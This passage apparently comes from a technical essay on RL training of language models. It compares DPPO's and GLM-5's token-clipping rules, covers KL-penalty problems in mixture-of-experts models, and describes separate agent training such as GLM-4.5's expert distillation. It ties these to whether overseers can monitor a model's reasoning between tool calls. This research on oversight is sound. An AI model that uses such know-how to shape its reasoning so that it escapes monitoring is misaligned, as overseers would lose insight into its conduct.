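Ivison and colleagues use an algorithm called DPPO, which drops a token from the update if the two copies' probabilities for it differ by more than 0.1. GLM-5's rule limits the ratio between the probabilities instead, so it can give the opposite result. If a token's probability is 0.001 in one copy and 0.005 in the other, DPPO keeps it and GLM-5's rule drops it. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.65, DPPO drops it and GLM-5's rule keeps it.

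Neither rule keeps the model close to a fixed reference, because the sampler regularly receives the trainer's new weights. A token's probability could rise by 0.05 between refreshes, pass the test every time, and go from 0.3 to 0.8 after ten refreshes.

The same technical differences make a reference penalty harder to use. Some large models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and the reference model may send the same token through different ones. *T1* dropped the KL penalty because it would have penalized the model for this difference. Sandha and colleagues had similar trouble with a smaller model, where routing and rounding alone kept a token-by-token penalty at 0.02 to 0.04 nats. Over 2,000 tokens, this noise could use up a budget of 20 nats before the model's behaviour changed. They therefore average over the whole run, although this lets opposite changes cancel out.

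### Separate training for agents

Some developers train reasoning and agent behaviour separately. For GLM-4.5, a predecessor of GLM-5, Zhipu AI trained three expert models, one each for reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, then distilled them into one model. The published details are not enough to determine how much pressure each stage put on the reasoning text. Good monitorability scores on mathematics problems may therefore be weak evidence about what such a model writes between tool calls, where overseers have more reason to read its reasoning.

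Separate pipelines would also let a developer use a strong $\beta_r$ for agent tasks and a weak one for mathematics, where the model may need new ways of reasoning. Distilling the resulting models into one could mix their reasoning styles, so the developer would also have to test the merged model's reasoning on agent tasks.
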